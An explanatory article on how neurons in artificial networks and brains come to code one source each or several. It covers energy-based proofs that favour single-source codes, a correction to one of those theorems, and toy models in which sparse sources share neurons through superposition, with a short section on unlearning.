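# One source per neuron or many: neural coding when sources outnumber neurons

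## What do single-source coding, mixed coding and superposition mean?

An artificial neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights set during training, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activity. For each input to the network, a layer of n neurons produces n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space.

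In both artificial neural networks and brains, researchers find some neurons that respond to a single recognisable property of the input and others that respond to several unrelated ones. One theory starts from the need to limit neural activity and predicts that each neuron will respond to one property. Another explains mixed responses by a shortage of neurons, which forces properties to share them. The two literatures often use different words for the same thing, so this section defines the terms first.

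A source is an underlying variable that a network has to represent. The literature on shared neurons calls it a feature, and nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They use the last and admit that it is slightly circular. This matters when comparing the two theories, because the definition assumes that a network with plenty of neurons would give each source its own, which is what the energy-based theory is meant to prove. The problem does not arise in a made-up example, because whoever makes it up chooses the sources.

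### Three sources in three neurons

A layer might have to represent whether a dog, a car and a tree each appear in an image. Each object is a source, with the value 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Here d, c and t are the three values, k is the number of sources and n is the number of neurons.

With three neurons, the simplest code copies one source to each neuron, so the activities are (d, c, t). This is an example of single-source coding, in which each neuron's activity depends on at most one source. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) calls such a code modular. Several neurons may follow the same source, and a neuron may follow none.

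The same three neurons could instead have the activities d + c, c + t and d + t. An image with only a dog then produces (1, 0, 1). Every neuron responds to two objects, but the code loses no information. Adding the first and third activities, subtracting the second and halving the result gives d, and similar sums give c and t. A map that recovers the sources from the neurons is called a readout. This one is linear because it only adds and subtracts multiples of the activities.

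A code is mixed when at least some of its neurons depend on several sources. Neuroscientists call such neurons mixed-selective. People who study artificial networks call them polysemantic, usually with the suggestion that the sources have nothing to do with each other. Mixing in this example does not come from any shortage, since the layer has a neuron for every source, and a fourth or a hundredth neuron would not by itself unmix anything. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an even simpler case. Start with two sources on two neurons and rotate the code by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both sources, but the two source directions stay at right angles, and rotating back restores the original code. (A source's direction is the list of activities that it produces when it alone has the value 1.)

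Asking whether a neuron codes for one source makes sense only in a layer with a privileged basis, where something in the architecture makes the individual neurons special directions. This is usually a nonlinearity, such as ReLU, that acts on each neuron separately. In a layer without a privileged basis, one can multiply all the activities by an invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the next set of weights, and get a network that computes the same thing with different neurons. Elhage and colleagues count word embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words) and the residual stream (the list of numbers to which successive layers of a transformer add their results) among such layers. A privileged basis makes sources more likely to line up with neurons, but they may not.

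### Three sources in two neurons

With only two neurons, the layer could keep the dog and the car and drop the tree, which is still single-source coding, but incomplete. To keep all three objects, the layer has to mix sources. Suppose a layer encodes k sources, in the weak sense that each source changes the activity of at least one neuron. If no neuron depends on two sources, then choosing one such neuron for each source gives k different neurons, so the layer has at least k neurons. A layer with fewer than k neurons therefore either has a neuron that carries more than one source or leaves some sources out.

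*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument under its usual name, the pigeonhole principle. The argument needs no assumption about energy, sparsity, linearity or training. Elhage and colleagues correctly write that polysemanticity is "inevitable" once a layer embeds more sources than it has neurons, but the argument guarantees only one polysemantic neuron, which is less than people sometimes conclude from it. The other n − 1 neurons could each code one source while that neuron codes all the rest. In the example, the activities could be d − c and t, so the second neuron codes only the tree, while the dog raises the first neuron's activity and the car lowers it.

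Another arrangement treats the three objects alike by giving them directions of length one in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the dog, (−1/2, √3/2) for the car and (−1/2, −√3/2) for the tree. The readout for each object multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching coordinate of the object's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

| Objects in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout for dog, car, tree |
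|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| tree | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| dog and tree | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| car and tree | −1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One object at a time comes back perfectly. Two come back at half strength. All three together land on the same point as an empty image, and no readout of any kind can tell those two apart. (The activities also go negative, so a layer of ReLU neurons could hold this code only on top of a constant baseline, a detail that matters once activity has a price.)

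The errors in the table are interference: the error in reading one source that another source causes by sharing its direction or neurons. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes it out for directions of length one. If $x_i$ is the value of source i and $w_i$ its direction, the readout before the ReLU is

$$x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j .$$

The first term is the wanted value and the sum is interference. Here every product $w_i \cdot w_j$ equals −1/2, so a car in the image lowers the reading for the dog by half a unit. If there is no dog, the reading would be −1/2, but the ReLU sets it to zero, which removes the error completely. Some overlap is unavoidable when sources outnumber neurons. Shi and colleagues give the classical lower bound on it. For k unit-length directions in n dimensions, the sum of the squared products over all ordered pairs of different directions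 is at least k(k − n)/n. For three sources and two neurons that is 1.5, which the 120-degree code meets exactly.

Interference matters more when sources occur together more often. The activity probability p is the chance that a source is nonzero on a given input, and a source with a small p is sparse. (Elhage and colleagues use S for the chance that a source is zero, so their S is 1 − p.) If each object appears independently in half of all images, half of all images contain at least two objects, and the table's readout gets those images wrong. At p = 0.05, it gets about 7 images in 1,000 wrong.

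How many sources fit into a layer also depends on the readout, so a claim about that number means little unless the readout is specified. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions for the colours red, green and blue, where a dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3) fall on the same point. They note that if at most two of the three colours are ever present, each point represents only one combination of values. Some readout can then recover pairs exactly, even though the one in the table halves them. Even a single neuron has a different value for each of the eight possible images if its activity is d + 2c + 4t. But reading the car from that neuron requires separating 2, 3, 6 and 7 from 0, 1, 4 and 5, which a weighted sum followed by a ReLU cannot do.

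### Where mixing and superposition part

Superposition means representing more sources than there are dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues offer a test. Tabulate the products of every direction with every other, including itself; the sources are in superposition if that table, as a matrix, has no inverse. The 120-degree code passes, because each row of its table adds up to zero. The three-neuron code with the activities d + c, c + t and d + t fails, although every one of its neurons is mixed. (A dropped source would also make the matrix non-invertible, so the test has to leave out any source that the layer does not represent.)

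Superposition in a layer of neurons implies mixing, by the counting argument, but mixing can occur without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes mixing as an observation and superposition as a proposed explanation of it, and reports that researchers and grantmakers regularly confuse the two. Shi and colleagues use a broader definition of superposition that requires only overlapping directions and a readout that recovers the sources to a stated tolerance. The three-neuron mixed code also meets this definition, so they need a further measure, the number of readable sources per dimension, to identify codes with more sources than dimensions. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing codes by whether sources outnumber neurons.

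### The two accounts

The energy account begins with networks that have at least as many neurons as sources. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) assume that activity cannot fall below zero and that a code should keep activity energy, the average squared activity of the neurons, low. For independent sources and a linear network of this size, they prove that the lowest-energy code that reproduces its data exactly is a single-source code, under some conditions on the data and the weights. Dorrell and colleagues assume more neurons than sources and replace independence with weaker conditions. One sufficient condition is range independence, which means that the extreme values of the sources occur in every combination, even if some combinations are rare. Where their conditions fail, the lowest-energy code is at least partly mixed, even though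 there are more neurons than sources. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the case where sources reach the network already linearly mixed. The number of neurons matters because a linear readout from n neurons can only produce values that lie in n dimensions, so it cannot recover more than n freely varying sources without error.

In the superposition account, Elhage and colleagues assume that there are far more useful sources than neurons in the network, that most of these sources are sparse, and that some matter more than others. They also do not require exact recovery, though a readout ending in a ReLU can filter out much of the interference. In the small networks they trained, sparse sources came to share dimensions, while each dense source either got its own dimension or was not represented. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains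 informally that if sources rarely combine, most combinations go unused, leaving room for the network to store other sources.

The two accounts are mathematically compatible because they make different assumptions about n, k and how good the readout has to be. They compete only as descriptions of a particular trained network, where nobody knows k in advance.

### Reading or deleting one thing

The difference matters to anyone who wants to find out what a network has learned about one subject, or to remove it. With a single-source code, they can look at the dog neurons or switch them off. With the mixed code on three neurons, switching off a neuron would damage two objects at once. They can instead read d with the linear readout and subtract d times the dog's direction (1, 0, 1), which removes the dog and leaves the car and the tree unchanged. This requires first finding the right combination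 of neurons, which exists but may be hard to find.

In the 120-degree code, no linear edit can remove the dog without affecting the car or the tree. The dog's direction is minus the sum of the other two, so any linear edit that leaves the car and the tree unchanged also leaves the dog unchanged. The natural edit, setting neuron 1 to zero, removes the dog's direction, but it also lowers the readout for a car on its own from 1 to 0.75 and moves an image with a car and a tree from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), the same point as an empty image.

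Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, measured this kind of damage in small networks that encode 16 sparse sources in four dimensions, with two of the sources, A and B, on opposite ends of one axis. Removing B's direction raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training B's output to stay silent, with the encoding frozen, did not harm A, but it did not delete B either. The silenced output had a detection score of 0.504, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring only the output's old bias, a single number, raised the score to 0.820, compared with 0.853 before the intervention. The networks are tiny and the experimenters imposed their geometry, so these results don't show how often this situation occurs in large models.

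In large models, the worry arises in unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that removing one capability or piece of knowledge without degrading others may require locating the components or directions that encode it. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), an update aimed at one entity, such as a person, also shifts the representations of every entity aligned with it, including ones that nobody asked to remove. That paper calls two entities superposed when their representations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer. This definition tests for overlap and does not compare the number of sources with the number of dimensions. Two entities might align because the layer has more sources than dimensions, or because they are alike, in which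 case adding neurons would not necessarily separate them.

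## Why does saving energy favour one source per neuron when neurons are plentiful?

If a neuron's activity cannot fall below zero, it needs a baseline above zero to follow a source that goes down as well as up. The baseline is the neuron's activity when the source is at its average value. A neuron that follows two sources usually needs a higher baseline than a neuron that follows one. Activity energy grows with the square of activity, so one high baseline uses more energy than two low ones, which is why saving energy favours one source per neuron.

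### The cost of a shared baseline

Suppose a dog and a car each appear in half of all images, independently of each other. The variable d is 1 when the dog is present and 0 otherwise, and c is defined the same way for the car. A neuron with activity d + c has the value 0 in a quarter of images, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter, so its average squared activity is 1.5. Two separate neurons with activities d and c have an average squared activity of 0.5 each, or 1 in total. The difference comes entirely from images with both objects, where the squared activity is 4 for the mixed neuron and 2 in total for the separate neurons.

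For the general case, shift each source so that its average is zero and write the mixed neuron as

$$z = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + b .$$

The weighted sources average out to zero, so b is both the baseline and the neuron's average activity. If the sources are uncorrelated, the neuron's energy is

$$\mathrm{E}[z^2] = w_1^2\,\mathrm{E}[s_1^2] + w_2^2\,\mathrm{E}[s_2^2] + b^2 .$$

Dorrell and colleagues compare this neuron with two separate ones, $w_1 s_1 + b_1$ and $w_2 s_2 + b_2$. The first two terms are the same in both codes, which leaves $b^2$ against $b_1^2 + b_2^2$. The cheapest baseline that keeps a neuron nonnegative is minus the lowest value of its weighted sum. If some input puts both weighted sources at their minimum together, the mixed neuron needs $b = b_1 + b_2$, and

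$$(b_1 + b_2)^2 = b_1^2 + b_2^2 + 2 b_1 b_2 .$$

The mixed neuron therefore uses $2b_1b_2$ more energy than two separate neurons. In the example with the dog and the car, both baselines are 1/2, so the extra energy is 0.5. If the two minima never occur together, $b$ can be smaller than $b_1 + b_2$, and the mixed neuron uses less energy once $b^2$ drops below $b_1^2 + b_2^2$.

No readout can tell from one mixed neuron's response, d + c, whether an image shows only a dog or only a car, so a fairer comparison gives both codes two neurons. If two independent sources are uniform between −1 and 1, each has variance 1/3. In the single-source code $(s_1 + 1,\; s_2 + 1)$, the variance contributes 2/3 to the energy and the baselines contribute 2. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives neurons that follow $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and each needs a baseline of $\sqrt{2}$. Both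 sources can still be recovered exactly, with readout weights that are no larger, and the variance still contributes 2/3, but the baselines now contribute 4.

The squaring is essential because, if energy were average activity, a baseline of $b_1 + b_2$ would use the same energy in one neuron as in two. Dorrell and colleagues prove that sources whose extremes occur in every combination favour separate neurons for any power of activity above one. At exactly one, they prove only that a single-source code is no worse than a mixed one. Whittington and colleagues tried a range of sparsity penalties, which penalise the sum of absolute activities, on uniform sources. None separated the sources, although people often expect such penalties to do so. If activities can go negative, such a penalty favours mixing the two uniform sources above, because the absolute activities add up to 1 on average in the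 single-source code and to 0.94 after the rotation.

### Two theorems for independent sources

Whittington and colleagues formalise this arithmetic in two theorems. Both assume that the k sources are independent, have mean zero and the same variance σ², and range from −a to a. Each neuron's activity is never negative and equals a weighted sum of the sources plus a baseline, where $M_{ji}$ is the weight of source i on neuron j.

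Theorem 1 holds the total variance of the neurons at some nonzero value C, so that the network cannot save energy by falling silent. Under these assumptions, every code with the lowest possible energy is a single-source code. The proof writes the energy, with the cheapest baselines filled in, as

$$\mathrm{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = \Big(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big) C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{i \neq l} |M_{ji}|\,|M_{jl}| .$$

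The first term is fixed. The second term is the sum of $2b_1b_2$ from the previous calculation over all neurons and pairs of sources. It is zero only when no neuron has two nonzero weights.

A code can satisfy Theorem 1 without representing every source. A single active neuron that follows a single source is enough to meet the theorem's conditions, and Whittington and colleagues use that code to show that the minimum is attainable. The theorem also needs no assumption about the number of neurons. It holds for a thousand sources and two neurons, because the code may leave out 998 or more of the sources.

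Theorem 2 closes this gap by requiring the code to reproduce some data. It adds the following assumptions:

- The data are m numbers, $x = Ds$, where the columns of D are at right angles and have the same length c.
- There are at least as many neurons as sources and at least as many data dimensions as neurons, $m \geq n \geq k$.
- A linear readout with an offset recovers the data from the neurons with zero error.
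- The squared readout weights add up to a fixed number K.

Every lowest-energy code is then single-source and has at least one neuron for every source. The last assumption is needed because a network could otherwise keep halving all its activities and doubling its readout weights, cutting its energy to a quarter each time without ever reaching a minimum.

The first part of the proof sets a lower bound on energy. Exact recovery means that the readout matrix W satisfies $WM = D$. Since D has rank k, M must also have rank k, which requires at least k neurons. A limited readout also cannot amplify very weak activity, so M must be large enough that the energy is at least $(\sigma^2 + a^2)k^2c^2/K$. Without a penalty for mixing, many codes would reach this bound, since reaching it only requires source directions that are orthogonal and equally long, and rotating a code preserves both properties.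 The second part adds the penalty, which rules out every rotation that leaves a neuron with two sources. With at least k neurons, some code reaches the bound without mixing sources.

So "plentiful" means only that there is a neuron for each source. For linear codes, *Convex Efficient Coding* shows that k neurons are enough to build the best single-source code. If that code is optimal with unlimited neurons, it stays optimal when the layer has only the neurons the code uses.

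The columns of D are often close to orthogonal, as the condition requires. For example, columns of independent random numbers are nearly orthogonal when the data have many dimensions. When the columns are not orthogonal, the readout weights also affect whether neurons mix sources. If two sources push the data in similar directions, the weights can be smaller when the sources' directions in the network also line up. *Convex Efficient Coding* includes this effect in an exact condition and finds that some datasets lead to mixing only because their sources overlap in the data, while others lead to separation only because of that overlap.

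### Why range matters more than independence

Independence is convenient for proofs, but real sources are rarely independent. Dorrell and colleagues replace it with an exact condition that applies to any finite dataset. Their network has more neurons than sources. It recovers the sources themselves with zero error, keeps its activities nonnegative, and minimises activity energy plus λ times the squared input and readout weights. Shift each source to average zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The optimal code is then single-source if and only if

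$$\Big(\min \sum_i w_i s_i\Big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j\, \mathrm{E}[s_i s_j] \;>\; \sum_i w_i^2\, (\min s_i)^2$$

for every set of weights w that mixes at least two sources. The right side is the cost of the baselines in separate neurons. The left side is the cost of the mixed neuron's baseline, plus whatever correlation between the sources adds to its energy or takes away.

λ does not appear in the inequality, which is a little surprising. For a fixed strength of representation of each source, the weights are smallest when the source directions are at right angles, as they always are in a single-source code. The weights therefore never count against separation, so only the activity energy determines whether separation is optimal. Conversely, suppose the inequality fails for some w. Moving a small amount of activity from each single-source neuron to a new, weakly active neuron with mixture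 w then lowers the activity energy and leaves the weight energy unchanged to first order. The optimal code is therefore at least partly mixed if the inequality fails for even one w.

The same condition can be stated geometrically. Each input is a point whose coordinates are its source values, and the convex hull of these points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Let F be the matrix with the squared minima $(\min s_i)^2$ on the diagonal and the negative covariances $-\mathrm{E}[s_i s_j]$ elsewhere. The optimal code is single-source exactly when the hull contains the set of points y with $y^\top F^{-1} y = 1$. This set is usually an ellipse. When F has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the set is unbounded, so no hull can contain it and the optimal code must mix sources.

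For two uncorrelated sources that range from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. If the points fill the whole square, the circle fits inside and the code is single-source. Removing every point with $|s_1| + |s_2| > c$, for some c between 1 and 2, cuts off all four corners. The averages and the correlation stay at zero by symmetry, and each source still reaches −1 and 1, so the circle does not change. The cuts reach the circle when c falls to $\sqrt{2}$. Comparing the baselines gives the same threshold. After a 45-degree rotation each neuron needs a baseline of $c/\sqrt{2}$, so the two baselines use energy $c^2$ in total, compared with 2 for the single-source code. At the threshold, each missing corner is a triangle with two sides of length 0.59, in a square with sides of length 2.

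Range independence is the special case in which the dataset includes all the corners. In this case, correlation cannot make the mixed code save energy. The minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minima, so the mixed neuron's activity is the sum of two parts, A and B, which are never negative. Its energy is $\mathrm{E}[A^2] + \mathrm{E}[B^2] + 2\,\mathrm{E}[AB]$. The last term averages nonnegative products, so a strong negative correlation can make it smaller but not negative. The argument also works when a source has several dimensions, such as an angle on a circle.

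Separation does not require range independence, as the square with slightly trimmed corners shows. The condition also treats a corner that occurs once in a million inputs the same as one that occurs constantly, which seems implausible for any real network. This equal treatment follows from requiring zero error, and a network that tolerates some error can ignore a rare corner.

### What trained networks do

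The theorems describe optimal codes, which training may not find. Whittington and colleagues began with a case that Theorem 2 nearly covers. They drew six independent sources, each uniform between 0 and 1, passed them through a random rotation, and trained a network to output six random weighted sums of them. The network had one hidden layer of 188 neurons, about thirty for each source. They trained it on 200,000 examples, with penalties on negative activity, high activity and large weights.

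They also trained networks with constraints removed, and the theory suggests why each omission should cause problems. Without nonnegativity, no neuron needs a baseline, so every rotation of the code uses the same energy. Without a penalty on activity, baselines add no energy. Without a penalty on weights, the network can keep shrinking its activity and enlarging its readout weights. Networks that combined nonnegativity with the energy penalties separated the six sources.

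Whittington and colleagues measured separation by dividing each active neuron's information about the source it carried most information about by the sum of its information about all six. They then rescaled the average so that 1 means complete separation. Several neurons could encode the same source without lowering the score. The method also worked in an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, which had ten neurons in its middle layer for six sources and wasn't given the number of sources. In deeper networks with nonlinear data, the first layers still mixed sources, and the mixing decreased towards the output.

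Dorrell and colleagues tested their condition more sharply with two datasets that differ by one point. With that point, the convex hull encloses the ellipse and the optimal code is single-source. Removing it makes the hull cut through the ellipse, and the optimal code then has mixed neurons. They also generated many other datasets, computed the best code for each and measured the angle between the weights of the most mixed neuron and the nearest source axis. The inequalities correctly predicted which datasets gave an angle of zero. The size of the violation also predicted fairly well how mixed the code was, although the theorem does not guarantee this. A standard measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not predict which codes would mix.

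Their what-where task tests the idea in a nonlinear network, which the theorem doesn't cover. The input is a 9 × 9 image with one bright pixel. The network must report which of nine regions contains the pixel ("where") and which of nine positions the pixel occupies within that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. The hidden layer has 25 ReLU neurons for these two sources, and the training loss penalises activity and weights. When all 81 combinations were equally common, the hidden layer split into one group of neurons for what and another for where. Networks without the constraints also solved the task, but with neurons that responded to both.

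Dorrell and colleagues then changed the training data in three ways, with five random starts for each experiment.

| Change to the 81 combinations | Extreme combinations | Effect on the hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Remove points from one corner, where both values are low | One corner disappears | One missing point was not enough to cause mixing, but larger cuts caused more and more |
| Remove points along the diagonals, from the middle outwards | Intact until the last step, which takes one point from each corner | Even the last step did not force mixing |
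| Duplicate points on the diagonal, which correlates the sources | All remain | Less mixing than a corner cut that creates the same statistical dependence |

The last row is the most informative because the amount of dependence is the same and only where it comes from differs. The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder with three sources and six neurons, and in an image model with 12 units for six properties of a rendered scene. All these experiments had at least twice as many neurons as sources, so any mixing occurred without a shortage of neurons.

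Dorrell and colleagues also used range to explain a disagreement about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice. Boccara and colleagues had found that the lattice warps towards rewarded places, so the cells code for both space and reward. Butler and colleagues had found that the cells remain purely spatial when rewards are present. In the first experiment, the possible reward locations stayed fixed for the day, which ruled out many combinations of position and reward. In the second, the animals also foraged for randomly placed rewards, so every combination could occur, even though some places were rewarded far more often. A linear recurrent network trained to track its position and its distance from a reward behaved in the same way. Its neurons represented the two separately unless every room had fixed rewards. The explanation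 fits the recordings well but was proposed after them, so a new experiment that removed only the extreme combinations would be a stronger test.

### The correction to Theorem 2

Theorem 2 above comes from the corrected paper that Whittington and colleagues posted on 20 October 2026, after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the original proof. The 2023 version of the theorem is false because it did not require a neuron's activity to be a linear function of the sources. The correction adds this requirement and also holds the size of the readout weights fixed, whereas the original only required it to be finite.

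When neurons outnumber sources, many different patterns of activity produce the same output. The published proof mistakenly leaves out the part of the activity that can differ without affecting the output. This part can change nonlinearly with the sources, and a network can use it to keep activities above zero with less energy than a constant baseline requires.

The counterexample has two independent sources, uniform between −1 and 1, and four neurons. Let $u = (s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and write $(t)_+$ for the ReLU of $t$. Two neurons have activities $(u)_+$ and $(-u)_+$, and the other two have $(v)_+$ and $(-v)_+$. Subtracting the second activity from the first in each pair recovers $u$ and $v$ exactly, and no neuron needs a baseline. All four neurons respond to both sources. The energy is the average of $u^2 + v^2$, which is 2/3. The best linear code with readout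 weights of the same size uses an energy of 4/3.

In this example, a code with one source per neuron uses the same energy as the mixed code. Without the rotation, the four neurons' responses are $(s_1)_+$, $(-s_1)_+$, $(s_2)_+$ and $(-s_2)_+$. Each neuron follows one source, the readout weights have the same size as before, and the energy is the average of $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, which is again 2/3. The example therefore does not show that saving energy favours mixing once neurons are nonlinear.

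| Code for two sources in four neurons | Linear, with baselines | Rectified pairs, no baselines |
|---|---|---|
| One source per neuron | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees, so neurons mix | 7/3 | 2/3 |

The linear codes leave two of the four neurons silent. A linear code uses more energy when rotated because rotation raises the baselines. A code without baselines uses the same energy at any angle because rotation does not change $s_1^2 + s_2^2$.

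Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative code with this size of readout can do better than 2/3. They compare the activity for a pair of source values with the activity for the opposite pair. A limited readout can tell the two apart only if the patterns differ by a certain amount, and nonnegative patterns achieve that difference with the least energy when no neuron is active in both. Rectified pairs meet this condition whether or not they are rotated. So the single-source code is still among the codes that use the least energy here, but saving energy doesn't favour it over the mixed ones.

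This changes how to read the what-where result. Each of the 81 combinations has its own pixel, so a ReLU neuron in that network can take any nonnegative value for each combination, and mixed rectified pairs were available. The values 1 to 9 are also symmetric around 5, as the values in the counterexample are around zero. The combined penalty on activity energy and readout weights would therefore have been the same for mixed and separate neurons, so something else must have led the networks to separate neurons. The penalty on input weights is a possible candidate. With one pixel per combination, the minimum penalty on a neuron's input weights is proportional to the variance of its activity. In the counterexample the variances add up to about 0.42 for the single-source pairs and 0.44 for the rotated ones, which slightly favours separation. This difference may not explain the result in the trained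 networks, and the path taken by training could also have played a part.

Rectified pairs also do not suit every source. The retina uses them, with ON cells that respond to increases and OFF cells that respond to decreases, and *Convex Efficient Coding* works out when this saves energy for a single variable I that is never negative. A pair is cheaper when the variable is usually somewhere in the middle of its range. The OFF neurons disappear from the optimal code when

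$$\mathrm{Prob}(I = 0) > \frac{\mathrm{E}[I]^2}{\mathrm{E}[I^2]} .$$

For a source that is either 0 or 1, such as the dog, this happens when its activity probability p is below 1/2. If the source is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when present, the threshold is p = 4/7. Below the threshold, the lowest-energy code for the source uses only neurons that stay silent when the source is absent. The tie in the counterexample depends on sources that go below their resting value as often as above it, so it may not hold for sparse sources.

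## Why do sparse sources share neurons in toy models of superposition?

The energy theorems don't cover networks with fewer neurons than sources, which Elhage and colleagues studied. Their network has no penalty on activity and is allowed to make errors.

The network compresses k source values into n numbers and then tries to restore them. Each source is independently zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network computes

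$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

W has n rows and k columns, and column $w_i$ is the direction of source i. The readout uses the same directions, as in the 120-degree code, but adds a bias $b_i$ before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 ,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on source i costs. In a real network, importance would correspond to how much a source helps with the task.

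The ReLU acts on the k outputs and leaves the n hidden neurons linear. Rotating all the directions together therefore changes what every neuron responds to without changing the loss, so the hidden layer has no privileged basis. The model can explain why sources share dimensions, but it cannot explain why a particular neuron carries a particular source. (Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, where rotation does matter.)

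### Why a linear network drops sources

Suppose first that there is no ReLU, and that the sources are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. Output j is then the sum of $(w_j \cdot w_i)\,x_i$ over all sources i. Squaring the error and averaging removes the cross terms, which leaves

$$\sum_j I_j\,(1 - \lVert w_j\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{j}\sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2 .$$

The first term is the network's loss from not representing sources, and it is zero when every direction has length one. Elhage and colleagues call the gain from reducing this term "feature benefit". The second term is interference, which is zero when all directions are at right angles. With more sources than neurons, the two terms cannot both be zero.

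The best compromise is to represent the n most important sources perfectly and drop the rest. The matrix $W^\top W$ has rank at most n, and no matrix of that rank can get the loss below the summed importances of the k − n least important sources, which is the loss from dropping them. Sharing neurons never gives a lower loss, though some shared codes match it when the sources are equally important. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart, each with squared length 2/3, give a loss of 1, the same as dropping one source of three. Sparsity doesn't change the best code, because making all sources rarer lowers their variances by the same factor and so only rescales the loss.

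### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU back in place, it helps to sort inputs by how many sources are active. If sources are rare enough, most inputs have no active source or only one. When no source is active, the right output is zero everywhere, and only a positive bias can cause an error. When only source i is active, the loss is

$$I_i\big(x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i\, x_i + b_j)^2 .$$

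The second term covers the silent sources, whose outputs should be zero. In the linear network, a product of −1/2 between two directions added as much error as a product of +1/2. With the ReLU, negative interference is removed, as it was in the 120-degree code, so a negative product adds no error unless the bias is positive.

Positive products still cause errors, but a negative bias can remove small errors. With a bias of −0.1, any interference up to 0.1 reads as zero. The bias also subtracts 0.1 from an active source's own reading. Making the source's direction longer compensates for this at only one value of the source.

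In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can have no positive products with one another, and n pairs of opposite directions reach that limit. A network that represents more than 2n sources must therefore handle some positive interference. In the trained networks, positive products and negative biases did appear when sources became very sparse.

Negative interference adds no loss when only one source is active, but if two sources with opposing directions are active together, each lowers the reading of the other. For a given pair this happens with probability p², whereas the loss from dropping a source is roughly proportional to p. So as sources become rarer, the loss from sharing falls faster than the loss from dropping. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use this comparison to show that when sources are sparse enough, giving n sources a dimension each and dropping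 the others is never the best code, because storing one more source opposite an existing one always lowers the loss.

### Two sources in one neuron

The smallest example has two sources and one neuron. The first source has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Three simple codes are possible: keep only the first source, keep only the second, or store both with weights 1 and −1.

If the network drops the second source, it reads the first perfectly. The second output is then a constant, and the best constant is the source's average value, p/2, which the bias can supply. The remaining error is the variance of the source, so the loss is

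$$I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

Dropping the first source instead costs p/3 − p²/4.

If the network stores the sources as opposites, the neuron's activity is $x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs with zero bias are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are correct when at most one source is active. When both are active, the larger source reads too low by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller source reads zero. Both errors therefore equal the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6. The loss is

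$$\frac{p^2(1 + I)}{6}.$$

At equal importance and p = 0.1, dropping a source costs 0.031 and sharing costs 0.0033. At p = 0.01, dropping costs about a hundred times as much as sharing. In general, sharing has the lowest loss of the three when p is below both

$$\frac{4I}{2 + 5I} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{4}{5 + 2I}.$$

| Importance of the second source | Sharing wins when p is below |
|---|---|
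| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.57 (exactly 4/7) |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.16 |

Sharing a neuron hurts performance more when the sources differ in importance, because the less important source interferes with one whose errors matter more. Above the thresholds, the network performs better when the neuron represents only the more important source.

These thresholds come from comparing three fixed codes, with zero bias in the shared one, but a trained network has more freedom. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting, varying the second source's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. Their phase diagram shows which code the networks reached in each region. They also drew a theoretical diagram by comparing the losses of the same three weight settings. Both diagrams have a region for each code and fairly sharp boundaries, which fits the calculation. In the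 trained version, though, the area where the three regions meet is blurred.

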